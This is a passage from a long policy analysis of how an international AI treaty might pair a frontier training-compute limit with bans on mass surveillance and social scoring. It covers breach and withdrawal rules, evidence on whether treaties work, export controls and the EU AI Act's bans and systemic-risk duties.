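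But no court could quickly impose that reading, and B's developers would have strong commercial reasons to prefer the other. The Commission observed that governments have often alleged a breach mainly as a pretext for ending a treaty they no longer wanted. A combined treaty would give governments more pretexts, since one that wanted to escape the training limit could look for a violation of any of the use bans.

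A combined treaty would also invite disputes over the exception for humanitarian treaties. A government could argue that a treaty largely about training compute doesn't have a "humanitarian character", so even its surveillance ban can be suspended. A human rights lawyer could argue that a rule against AI capable of mass killing protects the human person and so can't be suspended. If that second argument succeeded, no state could lawfully use Article 60 to resume training after a rival's forbidden run, and the treaty would lose one of its main deterrents. Two separate treaties would largely avoid both arguments.

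### Drafting a separation

Negotiators could settle these questions in the treaty, because its own rules on breach would take priority over Article 60. They might write:

1. A breach of the use bans does not entitle any party to suspend the training limit.
2. A breach of the training limit entitles any other party to suspend that limit, once the treaty's supervisory body has confirmed the breach or has failed to decide within seven days.
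3. No breach entitles any party to suspend the use bans.
4. A party may withdraw from the training limit and remain bound by the use bans.

The last clause is necessary because Article 44 normally allows a state to withdraw only from a whole treaty. A state that relies on another legal ground, such as a fundamental change of circumstances, can drop particular clauses if they can operate separately from the rest, the other parties did not treat them as an essential basis for joining, and continuing with the remainder would not be unjust.

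The training limit would probably fail the essential-basis condition, because many governments would have joined mainly to obtain it. A state with good grounds for abandoning the limit would then have to abandon the surveillance ban too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests such grounds might exist if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But the Vienna Convention requires a change that the parties did not foresee, and that would be hard to claim if experts had already described the danger in print.

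Threatening to end the training agreement over surveillance would be a poor way to enforce the use bans. Few governments would believe that their partners would risk a catastrophe over police cameras, and a government that carried out the threat would endanger people in every country, including the residents under surveillance. Some rights advocates might object that these clauses remove the main benefit of a combined treaty, and without the threat, the use bans would indeed have little more force than in a separate treaty.

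### Withdrawal

Finke reviewed nine arms control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the treaty once its goal is achieved. Their drafters were mostly concerned with states that want to leave early. The table gives the exit rules for five of these treaties and for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those rights.

| Treaty | Reason required | Notice | Who has left |
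|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Extraordinary events | 12 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | None | 12 months, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
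| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | No withdrawal clause | None | Nobody; North Korea tried in 1997 |

Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice (not six, as Finke states) and explain those events. The state itself decides whether the events justify leaving, so the clause slows a withdrawal and makes it public but can hardly prevent it. North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed its decision before the notice ran out, and left in 2003. Many parties don't recognise the withdrawal, but that did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

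The civil and political rights covenant has no exit clause, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in August 1997, a step that Evatt, in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, calls unprecedented. The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that supervises the covenant, responded in *General Comment 26 (61)* by applying Article 56 of the Vienna Convention. For treaties without an exit clause, that article allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw.

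The Committee found no intention to allow withdrawal from the covenant. The covenant lets a state withdraw its consent to complaints by other states, and the optional protocol negotiated alongside it has an exit clause, so the drafters knew how to write one and evidently chose to leave it out of the covenant. The Committee also argued that the covenant is not temporary by nature and that its rights belong to the people who live in a territory, so a government can't take those rights away by leaving.

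The argument from drafting is stronger. The Genocide Convention and the 1949 Geneva Conventions give people protections that are at least as fundamental, yet they all permit withdrawal, as the International Law Commission pointed out in 1966. The Committee's comments don't formally bind states, but this one had some practical success, because North Korea later resumed reporting to the Committee.

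Negotiators of an AI treaty could follow the covenant and allow no withdrawal from the use bans, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept a training limit they could never leave. A single exit clause for the whole treaty would make the surveillance ban as easy to abandon as the training limit. A state that left would keep any obligations it has under other international law, as Article 43 of the Vienna Convention provides. It would still have to respect privacy if it belonged to the covenant, but no other treaty would limit its training compute.

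### How a training limit might end

Finke also examines how an agreement could end because it succeeded. He assumes a compute limit between NATO's members and China, and compares possible conditions for raising it. He gives most weight to how accurately a condition tracks whether AI development has become safe, followed by national sovereignty, ease of checking and precedent.

No condition does well on all four. A fixed time limit is easy to check but has little to do with safety, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition, but scientists don't agree on how much progress would be enough. Governments could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an accident.

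Finke's solution is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. A party that saw a country outside the agreement start building one could be free of the limit by the time it was ready. If no outside country were capable of developing frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

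An expiry date makes sense for a compute limit, which is only a proxy for danger and may become unnecessary if researchers learn to control more powerful models. It would be a mistake for use bans, because no discovery would make it acceptable to track dissidents. If a combined treaty had one five-year term, its ban on mass surveillance could lapse because governments had failed to agree about AI safety research. Any expiry date should therefore apply only to the compute limit.

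### Evidence on what treaties achieve

Legal consequences matter only if they influence what governments do, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) identified 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail, which covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, security, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea had, on average, no statistically significant effect.

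Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Their examples of enforcement are financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Human rights treaties usually rely on these tools, so use bans enforced the same way may not work well.

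The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already proposed comparing treaties by subject and enforcement. It counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier described enforcement more narrowly, as a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other authority. A critical report alone would not meet that definition.

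The association doesn't prove that sanctions make treaties work, because states may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The review also converted very different outcomes into a common statistical score that reflects both how large an effect was and how clearly a study detected it. The evidence for many treaties is thin, and statistical studies can't easily count the wars or pandemics that a security treaty prevented.

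It is also unclear whether a training limit would work like the security treaties in the sample. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because each state can withdraw its concessions when another cheats. States could similarly stop observing a training limit when another breaks it, but a violation can do irreversible damage before anyone responds.

The dispute over whether treaties change behavior is older for human rights treaties. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified treaties generally behaved better than those that had not, but violations were common. Hathaway wrote in a later article that, on average, the torture practices of countries inside and outside the Convention against Torture were almost impossible to tell apart. She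 argued that governments can join a treaty to express support for a principle and face few consequences if they then ignore it.

The political scientist Beth Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She used statistical methods meant to separate a treaty's effect from a government's existing willingness to reform. In her account, treaties work mainly inside a country, by giving lawyers, campaigners and legislators something to demand. They help most where democracy is new or incomplete, because people there have both a reason to organise and some chance of success. They do little in stable dictatorships. *Justice Lost*, a study of the most repressive states, considered whether such governments merely need more time and found little improvement even after many years.

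Governments choose which treaties to join, so none of these studies can compare countries as a randomised trial would. A reforming government that ratifies a treaty might have changed the law anyway. Hoffman and colleagues found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights ratings from Amnesty International, but this does not establish that the treaty harmed children. If Amnesty's researchers became better at finding abuses, a country's rating could also fall without any change in its conduct.

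Together, the studies suggest that a surveillance ban would achieve most in countries with active courts and campaigners, and that negotiators should at least try to add penalties. Fines like those in the EU AI Act fall mainly on companies, so a treaty would need penalties that affect governments. Expulsion, one of Poirier and Hoffman's examples, would be a mistake in a combined treaty. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, and six months later Russia also ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Nikolay Glukhin could still win his face-recognition case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023 because the police had arrested him in 2019, while the Convention applied. If Moscow police identify a protester the same way today, the protester can't take the case to that court.

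If the parties to a combined treaty expelled a state for mass surveillance, the state's residents would lose the treaty's protection and its developers would no longer be bound by the training limit. The parties could instead suspend the state's voting rights or its access to shared research, and keep it bound by every prohibition.

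## Export controls that apply human rights criteria

Governments can also act before a breach by refusing to sell another state the equipment it would need to commit one. Many already consider both security and human rights when they decide whether a company may export weapons or surveillance equipment. A combined AI treaty could copy this practice fairly easily, but an export licence restricts only what a foreign buyer receives, so the exporting government can still use the same product at home.

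### How an official decides on an arms export

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms. Its export rules also cover ammunition and parts that a buyer could assemble into these weapons. AI chips and software aren't in any of the eight categories.

Suppose a company asks for a licence to sell armoured vehicles to a foreign police force. Under Articles 6 and 7, the official who handles the request has to take four steps:

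1. Absolute prohibitions. The official must refuse if the sale would breach a UN arms embargo or another relevant treaty obligation. The same applies if the exporting state knows that the buyer would use the vehicles for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.
2. Risk assessment. If no prohibition applies, the official assesses whether the sale would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. The official also considers whether the police could use the vehicles in serious violations of human rights law or the laws of war, or to help terrorists or organised criminals.
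3. Mitigation. The official considers whether anything could reduce these risks, such as a programme that both governments agree on.
4. Refusal. If an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains, the official must refuse the licence.

Control Arms (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, points out that the first step also requires a risk assessment, although only Article 7 mentions one. It adds that officials must consider all relevant information reasonably available to the state as a whole. If the embassy has reported that police fire on protesters, the licensing office can't excuse itself by saying it never saw the report.

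The treaty does not define "overriding". A government could take it to mean a risk that outweighs the sale's benefits to peace and security, or a risk too serious to accept. The choice can decide a case, as a British dispute over fighter aircraft shows.

### The dispute over F-35 parts

In September 2024 the British government suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. It had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, and that there was a clear risk that Israel would use the equipment in serious violations of them. But it made an exception for parts for the F-35, a fighter aircraft that Britain builds with the United States and six other countries. Companies could keep supplying the parts unless they could identify them as going to Israel.

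Israel draws spare parts for its F-35s from a global pool, and the British government usually could not tell who would receive a British-made part. The Defence Secretary advised that Britain could not stop its parts from reaching Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, and that this disruption would seriously harm international peace and security.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception in court. It argued that Article 6 requires a state to refuse a sale if it ought to know of the risk that the buyer will commit one of the listed crimes. The government replied that the article applies only if the state actually knows the buyer will do so. Al-Haq also argued that Article 7 requires a state to refuse a sale if serious violations are more likely than not. The government thought it could weigh the risk of violations against the benefits to peace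 and security, and that the immediate danger of disrupting the programme was greater.

In *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), the High Court refused to let the claim proceed and did not decide who was right. It refused partly because decisions about so important a defence programme belong to ministers who answer to Parliament. Parliament had also not made the treaty part of domestic law. Al-Haq relied on Britain's published licensing criteria, which require respect for the country's treaty obligations, but the judges found that the minister had made the exception outside those criteria. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2025, holding that this finding left two of the three remaining grounds unarguable (*The King on the application of Al-Haq*, 2025). According to GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses permission to challenge decision* (2025),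 campaigners cannot challenge the decision further in the courts, and it is now a matter for Parliament and voters.

Dutch campaigners did better in a case about the same aircraft. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) held that the Arms Trade Treaty's criteria apply within Dutch law, and that a minister who reassesses a licence must use them. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence, this time asking whether there was a clear risk of serious violations. But it held that a lower court was wrong to answer that question itself.

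The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold* reports that Dutch ministers then barred exports of the parts to Israel for another six months because they thought it too soon after the October ceasefire to judge the risk. In PAX's *Crucial victory*, one of the claimants celebrated this as an admission that a clear risk existed, but the ministers did not admit that by finding it too early to judge.

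The British criteria had an effect, because the government suspended other licences even though it wanted good relations with Israel. But it set the criteria aside when following them would have damaged a defence programme that Britain depends on. Negotiators of an AI treaty should therefore be wary of a single balancing test. If officials may weigh rights against security, a government can cite the security benefits of a sale to justify supplying a repressive buyer.

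Britain's ordinary export licensing criteria offer a better model. The first bars the government from granting a licence that would breach its obligations under the nuclear, biological or chemical weapons treaties. The second bars it from granting one if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods for internal repression. Either ground is enough for refusal, so officials don't have to decide which matters more.

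The treaty is also weak after a sale. Under Article 7(7), a state that learns of new risks is only "encouraged" to reassess a licence. The Dutch court found no duty to reassess, though a state that chooses to do so must apply the treaty's criteria (Verfassungsblog, 2025). This gap is larger for AI than for armoured vehicles, because a supplier may send software updates for years and the police can add an opposition party to a watch list overnight. An AI treaty should make reassessment compulsory and require suppliers to stop updates when a licence ends.

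### Exporters outside the treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. Of the 50 largest arms exporters of 2021–2025, 33 were parties, 11 had only signed and 5 had not joined, according to Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026). The 33 parties accounted for less than half of the trade.

The United States, the largest arms exporter, signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it no longer intended to join. China joined in 2020. Russia has never signed, and a Russian diplomat said in October 2026 that the country has no plans to join, according to RT's *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026).

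A buyer that one exporter refuses can often find another. The same would be true of face-recognition software, which companies in many countries sell. But very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so refusals by a handful of governments could be effective. An export rule in a combined treaty would therefore probably limit frontier AI more than surveillance, even if officials applied the human rights and catastrophic-risk tests equally strictly.

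### Controls on surveillance equipment

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states, including the United States and Russia but not China. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. The lists are not legally binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

In 2013 the group added two kinds of surveillance technology to its control list. One was equipment and software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device works. The other was equipment that can search traffic on a national-scale internet network for particular people and map their contacts.

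The group's stated purpose is international security, so a government can control these items without applying any human rights test. Security researchers complained that the wording of the first addition could require licences for tools they used to find and fix vulnerabilities. In 2017 the group added exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

EU law does include a human rights test. In its dual-use regulation, the European Union (2021) tells national authorities to consider in particular whether buyers might use surveillance items for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The regulation also contains "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for a product that isn't on any list. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, the older catch-alls covered three kinds of product:

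- items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction
- items for military use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for illegally exported military equipment

Article 5 added a fourth catch-all control, for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for such use. If the exporter discovers this through its own checks, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. One regulation therefore already uses the same legal method against weapons of mass destruction and repression.

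Article 5 covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", a definition quoted in WorldECR's *EU Council approves new guidelines on cyber-surveillance export controls* (2024). A company could argue that it designed its face-recognition model to unlock phones, or that cameras on a public street aren't covert. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* says that products for billing, marketing or network security are generally outside the control, and that the United States has no equivalent catch-all.

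EU countries rarely refuse applications to export cyber-surveillance items. In 2024 they received 320, approved 293 and refused 13, according to a Commission report in the Council of the EU's records. Refusals made up about 4% of these decisions and appeared to be falling. Across all dual-use goods, EU countries denied 487 transactions that year (European Commission, 2026).

A low refusal rate could mean that officials are lenient, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. The figures are also of little use for judging the new catch-all, because 233 of the applications were for telecommunications interception systems, which the EU already lists.

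SIPRI expects that the catch-all could close gaps in the lists. The Belgian research group GRIP is more doubtful in *Cybersurveillance and human rights-based catch-all controls* (2022), because the regulation defines its human rights terms poorly or not at all, so exporters may not know when they need a licence. A rule meant to cover products that don't exist yet will always leave some uncertainty. But companies that can't tell whether a sale is legal may abandon harmless sales, or choose the most convenient reading and sell anyway.

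### A request for chips and a face-recognition model

Suppose a foreign interior ministry wants to buy 2,000 AI chips, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100, and a face-recognition model. It says it will use them to find missing children and wanted criminals on the capital's 10,000 street cameras. The Arms Trade Treaty covers neither product, and Article 5 of the EU regulation might cover the model but not general-purpose chips. So assume that a combined AI treaty applies the four licensing steps to both products and also contains the Scher draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

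| Step | Facts for the rights test | Facts for the catastrophic-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | Knowledge that the ministry will track dissidents | Knowledge that someone will use the chips for an illegal training run |
| Risk assessment | Past arrests of protesters; whether searches need a warrant; names on the watch list | Number of chips; connections between them; who else can use them |
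| Mitigation | Search logs; independent audits; an end to updates after abuse | Fewer chips; a monitored site; slow connections between chips |
| Refusal | A clear risk of repression remains | A clear risk of illegal training remains |

The size of the order matters most for the catastrophic-risk test. The camera network needs about three chips, or perhaps 250 under much less favourable assumptions. By comparison, 2,000 chips running at 40% of full speed would reach the training limit in about two weeks. The ministry may have an innocent explanation, such as plans to run large language models, but the official should ask for it.

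The number of chips matters much less for the human rights test than for the catastrophic-risk test, because a ministry could watch the whole capital with three chips. To apply the rights test, the export official needs to know whether the police have arrested people for peaceful protest and whether a court controls police searches. The official would learn almost nothing from this evidence about the risk of a dangerous training run.

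If the ministry has misdescribed why it wants the equipment, the official has less reason to trust any of its promises, and this matters for both tests.

The two risks also need separate mitigation. Suppose the official cuts the order to 16 chips, the most that the Scher draft would allow outside a monitored facility. Those chips would need about five years to reach the training limit, so the catastrophic risk from this sale would be small, but the risk to protesters would not change. If the ministry has a record of arresting protesters and refuses to keep search logs, the official should refuse the model, and probably the 16 chips as well, since the ministry could use them to run another supplier's model.

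A ministry with a good human rights record, independent courts and proper logs could receive the model and the 16 chips, but it would have to accept monitoring to receive all 2,000 chips.

Officials can usually judge the rights risk from one application, but to judge the catastrophic risk they also need to know what other countries have sold to the same buyer. If 125 exporting countries each approved the sale of 16 chips to one ministry, that ministry would have 2,000. Annual reports like those under the Arms Trade Treaty would not be enough to prevent this, because governments may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. An AI treaty would need a shared record of licences that officials could check before approving a sale, and it could link that record to a register of chips.

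### Restrictions on buyers and restrictions at home

This precedent shows that one official can apply a rights test and a security test to the same request, but not that governments will accept either test for their own conduct. In the Arms Trade Treaty's preamble, the parties reaffirm each state's right to control conventional arms "exclusively within its territory". Article 2(3) exempts weapons that a state moves abroad for its own use, as long as it keeps ownership. A government that refuses to sell armoured vehicles to a foreign police force can use identical ones against protesters at home without breaching the treaty.

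Export controls don't cover domestic sales or use, and this gap would undermine both kinds of AI prohibition. An EU company doesn't need an export licence to sell face-recognition software to the police in its own city. A frontier developer that trains a dangerous model in its own country, on chips it already owns, exports nothing at that stage. Most frontier developers are in countries that export AI technology rather than depend on imports, so export controls would miss many of the training runs that a catastrophic-risk prohibition is meant to stop.

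Exporting states may have accepted export rules partly because the rules cost them some sales but don't restrict their own police and armed forces. If a treaty only controlled exports, countries without an AI industry would have reason to object, because exporters would be judging their conduct without accepting the same limits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this imbalance. Article I bans each party from making or using chemical weapons, and from transferring them or helping anyone else do what the treaty prohibits. An AI treaty could likewise use export controls to stop its parties from helping others do what they have agreed not to do themselves.

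## The EU AI Act: use bans and duties for the largest models in one law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans certain uses of AI inside the Union, by public authorities as well as companies. An EU firm may still build a social-scoring system for a customer elsewhere if nobody sells or uses it in the Union. A separate chapter sets duties for the developers of the largest models, so one binding law already covers both uses of AI and powerful models. But these duties fall short of a catastrophic-risk prohibition, because they require developers to manage the risks of dangerous capabilities without forbidding the capabilities.

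### The original eight bans

Article 5 began with eight prohibited practices:

- manipulation or deception that causes significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in a way that causes significant harm
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
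- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by race, religion, political opinion or similar traits inferred from their bodies
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions

These bans bind providers, who put a system on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. The ban on social scoring applies when someone evaluates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment. The treatment must also be either out of proportion to the behaviour or unrelated to the setting the data came from. A bank can therefore still refuse a loan to someone who missed earlier repayments.

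*Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act, says that no assessment, paperwork or consent can make a practice lawful if Article 5 bans it. That is broadly right, but police may use live face recognition for a few listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves.

The Act has no general ban on mass surveillance. Its ban on live searches does not cover police searches of recorded video, which the law treats as a "high-risk" use that needs safeguards. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for systems used this way until December 2027.

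### Duties for models with systemic risk

Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and add duties for those with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the Scher draft, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users, which partly protects the law against its compute threshold becoming outdated.

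Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

Suppose tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer would probably break Article 55 by selling the model in the EU without adequately reducing the risk, though training it would not break the Act. The Commission could then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which could amount to a ban on that model. But the Commission would decide only after examining the case, whereas under a catastrophic-risk prohibition every developer would know in advance what it must not build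 or release.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, comes a little closer to a prohibition. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. However, each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

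### The two sets compared

| | Prohibited practices | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly the purpose of a system or its effect on people | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers, including public authorities | The model's provider |
| Start | Bans: 2 February 2025; fines: 2 August 2025 | Duties: 2 August 2025 (2027 for models already on the market); Commission's enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 |
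| Supervisor | Mainly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| National security | Exempt if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Member states keep their national security powers; a model on the civilian market remains covered |
| Research | Mostly exempt before release, but not tests in real-world conditions | Mostly exempt before release, but the developer may have to notify the Commission during training |

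For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures. In both columns, that is the percentage once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €1.4 billion (7%) for a banned practice, but only €600 million (3%) for releasing a model whose systemic risks it had not managed. The gap is defensible while one set of rules contains clear bans and the other requires adequate precautions, but a treaty that banned dangerous models outright would have no reason to copy it.

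The AI Act's exemptions for companies are narrower than those in the Council of Europe's convention, which the EU has ratified. For example, a provider that builds its model into a system for its own use in the Union is normally treated as having placed the model on the market, whereas the convention leaves the status of such internal use unclear. The Act exempts some purely internal uses, but not when the model poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Developers outside the Union can use such models internally in their own countries without falling under the Act's duties.

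### A model that a city uses for social scoring

The developer in the earlier example has 10,000 chips that use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If it plans to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The training run passes it after about 29 days, but since the developer booked the chips in advance, the notice may be due before the run is halfway through. The Commission doesn't have to approve the run, and because of the research exemption, it's doubtful how much the Commission could do to stop it. Before release, the developer tests the model, reduces the risks it finds and secures its computers.

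A city's housing office then uses the developer's AI assistant to read residents' files. The assistant scores each family on parking fines, school absences and complaints from neighbours, and families with low scores move down the waiting list for a flat. The office has almost certainly broken the ban on social scoring, which applies to small models as well as large ones.

A national authority supervises the city, while the AI Office supervises the developer for both the model and the assistant. If the city had built its own scoring tool on the model, the national authority would supervise that too. The national authority can order the scoring to stop, but the city may not face the 7% fine, because Article 99 lets each member state decide to what extent public bodies can be fined. A resident could get a better result by challenging the score in court.

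The developer has probably not broken Article 5 if it sold a general assistant and did not promote it for scoring people. But the European Commission, in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), expects providers to build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable banned uses and to exclude those uses in their terms. The guidelines are non-binding and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

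The city's conduct could also matter under Article 55, because the definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights that can spread widely. One housing office's use of the assistant would hardly meet that definition, but if hundreds of cities began using it in the same way, the developer might have to treat social scoring as a systemic risk of its model. Either way, the developer's risk management would not excuse the city, and a ruling against the city would not make the model illegal.

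### The bans added in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act. It mostly simplified or delayed obligations, but it also added two bans that started to apply on 2 December. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without their consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments did not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

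The new bans test providers and deployers differently. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A provider breaks them in either of two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. The system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", no significant technical modification is necessary, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

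The second case resembles a capability test, so Article 5 no longer deals only with purposes and effects. Treaty negotiators could adapt the wording to biological weapons, for example by forbidding the release of any model that can foreseeably and repeatedly help someone make one, unless the developer has installed adequate safeguards.

The borrowed wording would be too weak without changes. The preamble to the amendments says the bans should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make such images, so they restrict release and use but not training. It also accepts safeguards that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. That may be a fair standard for an image generator with millions of users, but with biological weapons a single failure could kill thousands of people, and even the best available safeguards may be inadequate.

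### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in early 2026, a year after the first bans took effect, that no regulator had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. It described the responsible authorities as highly scattered, and sometimes several authorities in one country enforce different bans. Some companies may have dropped illegal products in time, which would leave no public record. But slow preparation is probably part of the reason, because the EU cited delays in setting up national authorities when it postponed the high-risk rules.

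The new bans brought more visible activity, some of it under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. On 2 December the Commission used that law to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). People can complain to a national authority or the AI Office, depending on the AI system, or go directly to court. Companies must already comply with the new bans, but the Commission's guidelines on them are still a draft, open for consultation until 8 January 2027.

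The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, test a model itself, and request that the developer change or withdraw it. It doesn't have to publish its information requests, so outsiders can't easily judge how actively it uses this power. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, so a fine within the first four months would have been unusually quick.

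The July amendments also complicated the division of work between supervisors. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It therefore enforces Article 5 against the companies behind some popular chatbots. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and question staff, with help from the national police if someone obstructs them.

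### What a treaty could copy

The Act shows that two kinds of AI rule can share a text and basic terms, such as "provider" and "placing on the market", while having different triggers, start dates, supervisors and amendment procedures. The Commission can revise the compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member governments) objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Changing the bans in Article 5 requires a new law. A treaty could similarly make its compute limits easier to change than its bans by putting the limits in a technical annex.

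The AI Office may use information from its inspections of AI systems only for the purposes of the Act. Because the Act contains both use bans and duties for the largest models, an inspector who finds evidence of social scoring while checking a chatbot's safeguards can use that evidence, unlike an inspector under the Scher draft. But the EU's legislators did not give the AI Office exclusive oversight of systems provided by police and border authorities. If EU governments preferred national supervision of those systems, governments elsewhere are unlikely to give foreign inspectors more freedom.

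Developers can also see the case against them, answer it and ask a court to review a fine. The Scher draft lacks these procedural rights. They do not prevent strict supervision, since the AI Office must respect them but can still search offices.

### What depends on the European Union

A treaty would not have the EU's courts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and companies cannot opt out of its jurisdiction. National judges apply the Act directly, without waiting for their parliaments to adopt it. If a member state fails to enforce the Act, the Commission can take that state to the Court, which can eventually impose financial penalties. States that join a treaty normally face an international court only if they have agreed to its jurisdiction, and the governments most important to a frontier AI agreement may not agree.

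Access to the European market gives the Act much of its influence abroad. Its scope clause, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. An American developer that wants European customers therefore has a commercial reason to comply, but a military laboratory or a company that sells only at home does not. Even if the Commission ordered a dangerous model off the European market, the developer could keep running it elsewhere. The threat of losing customers is even weaker against a foreign interior ministry that watches its own population.

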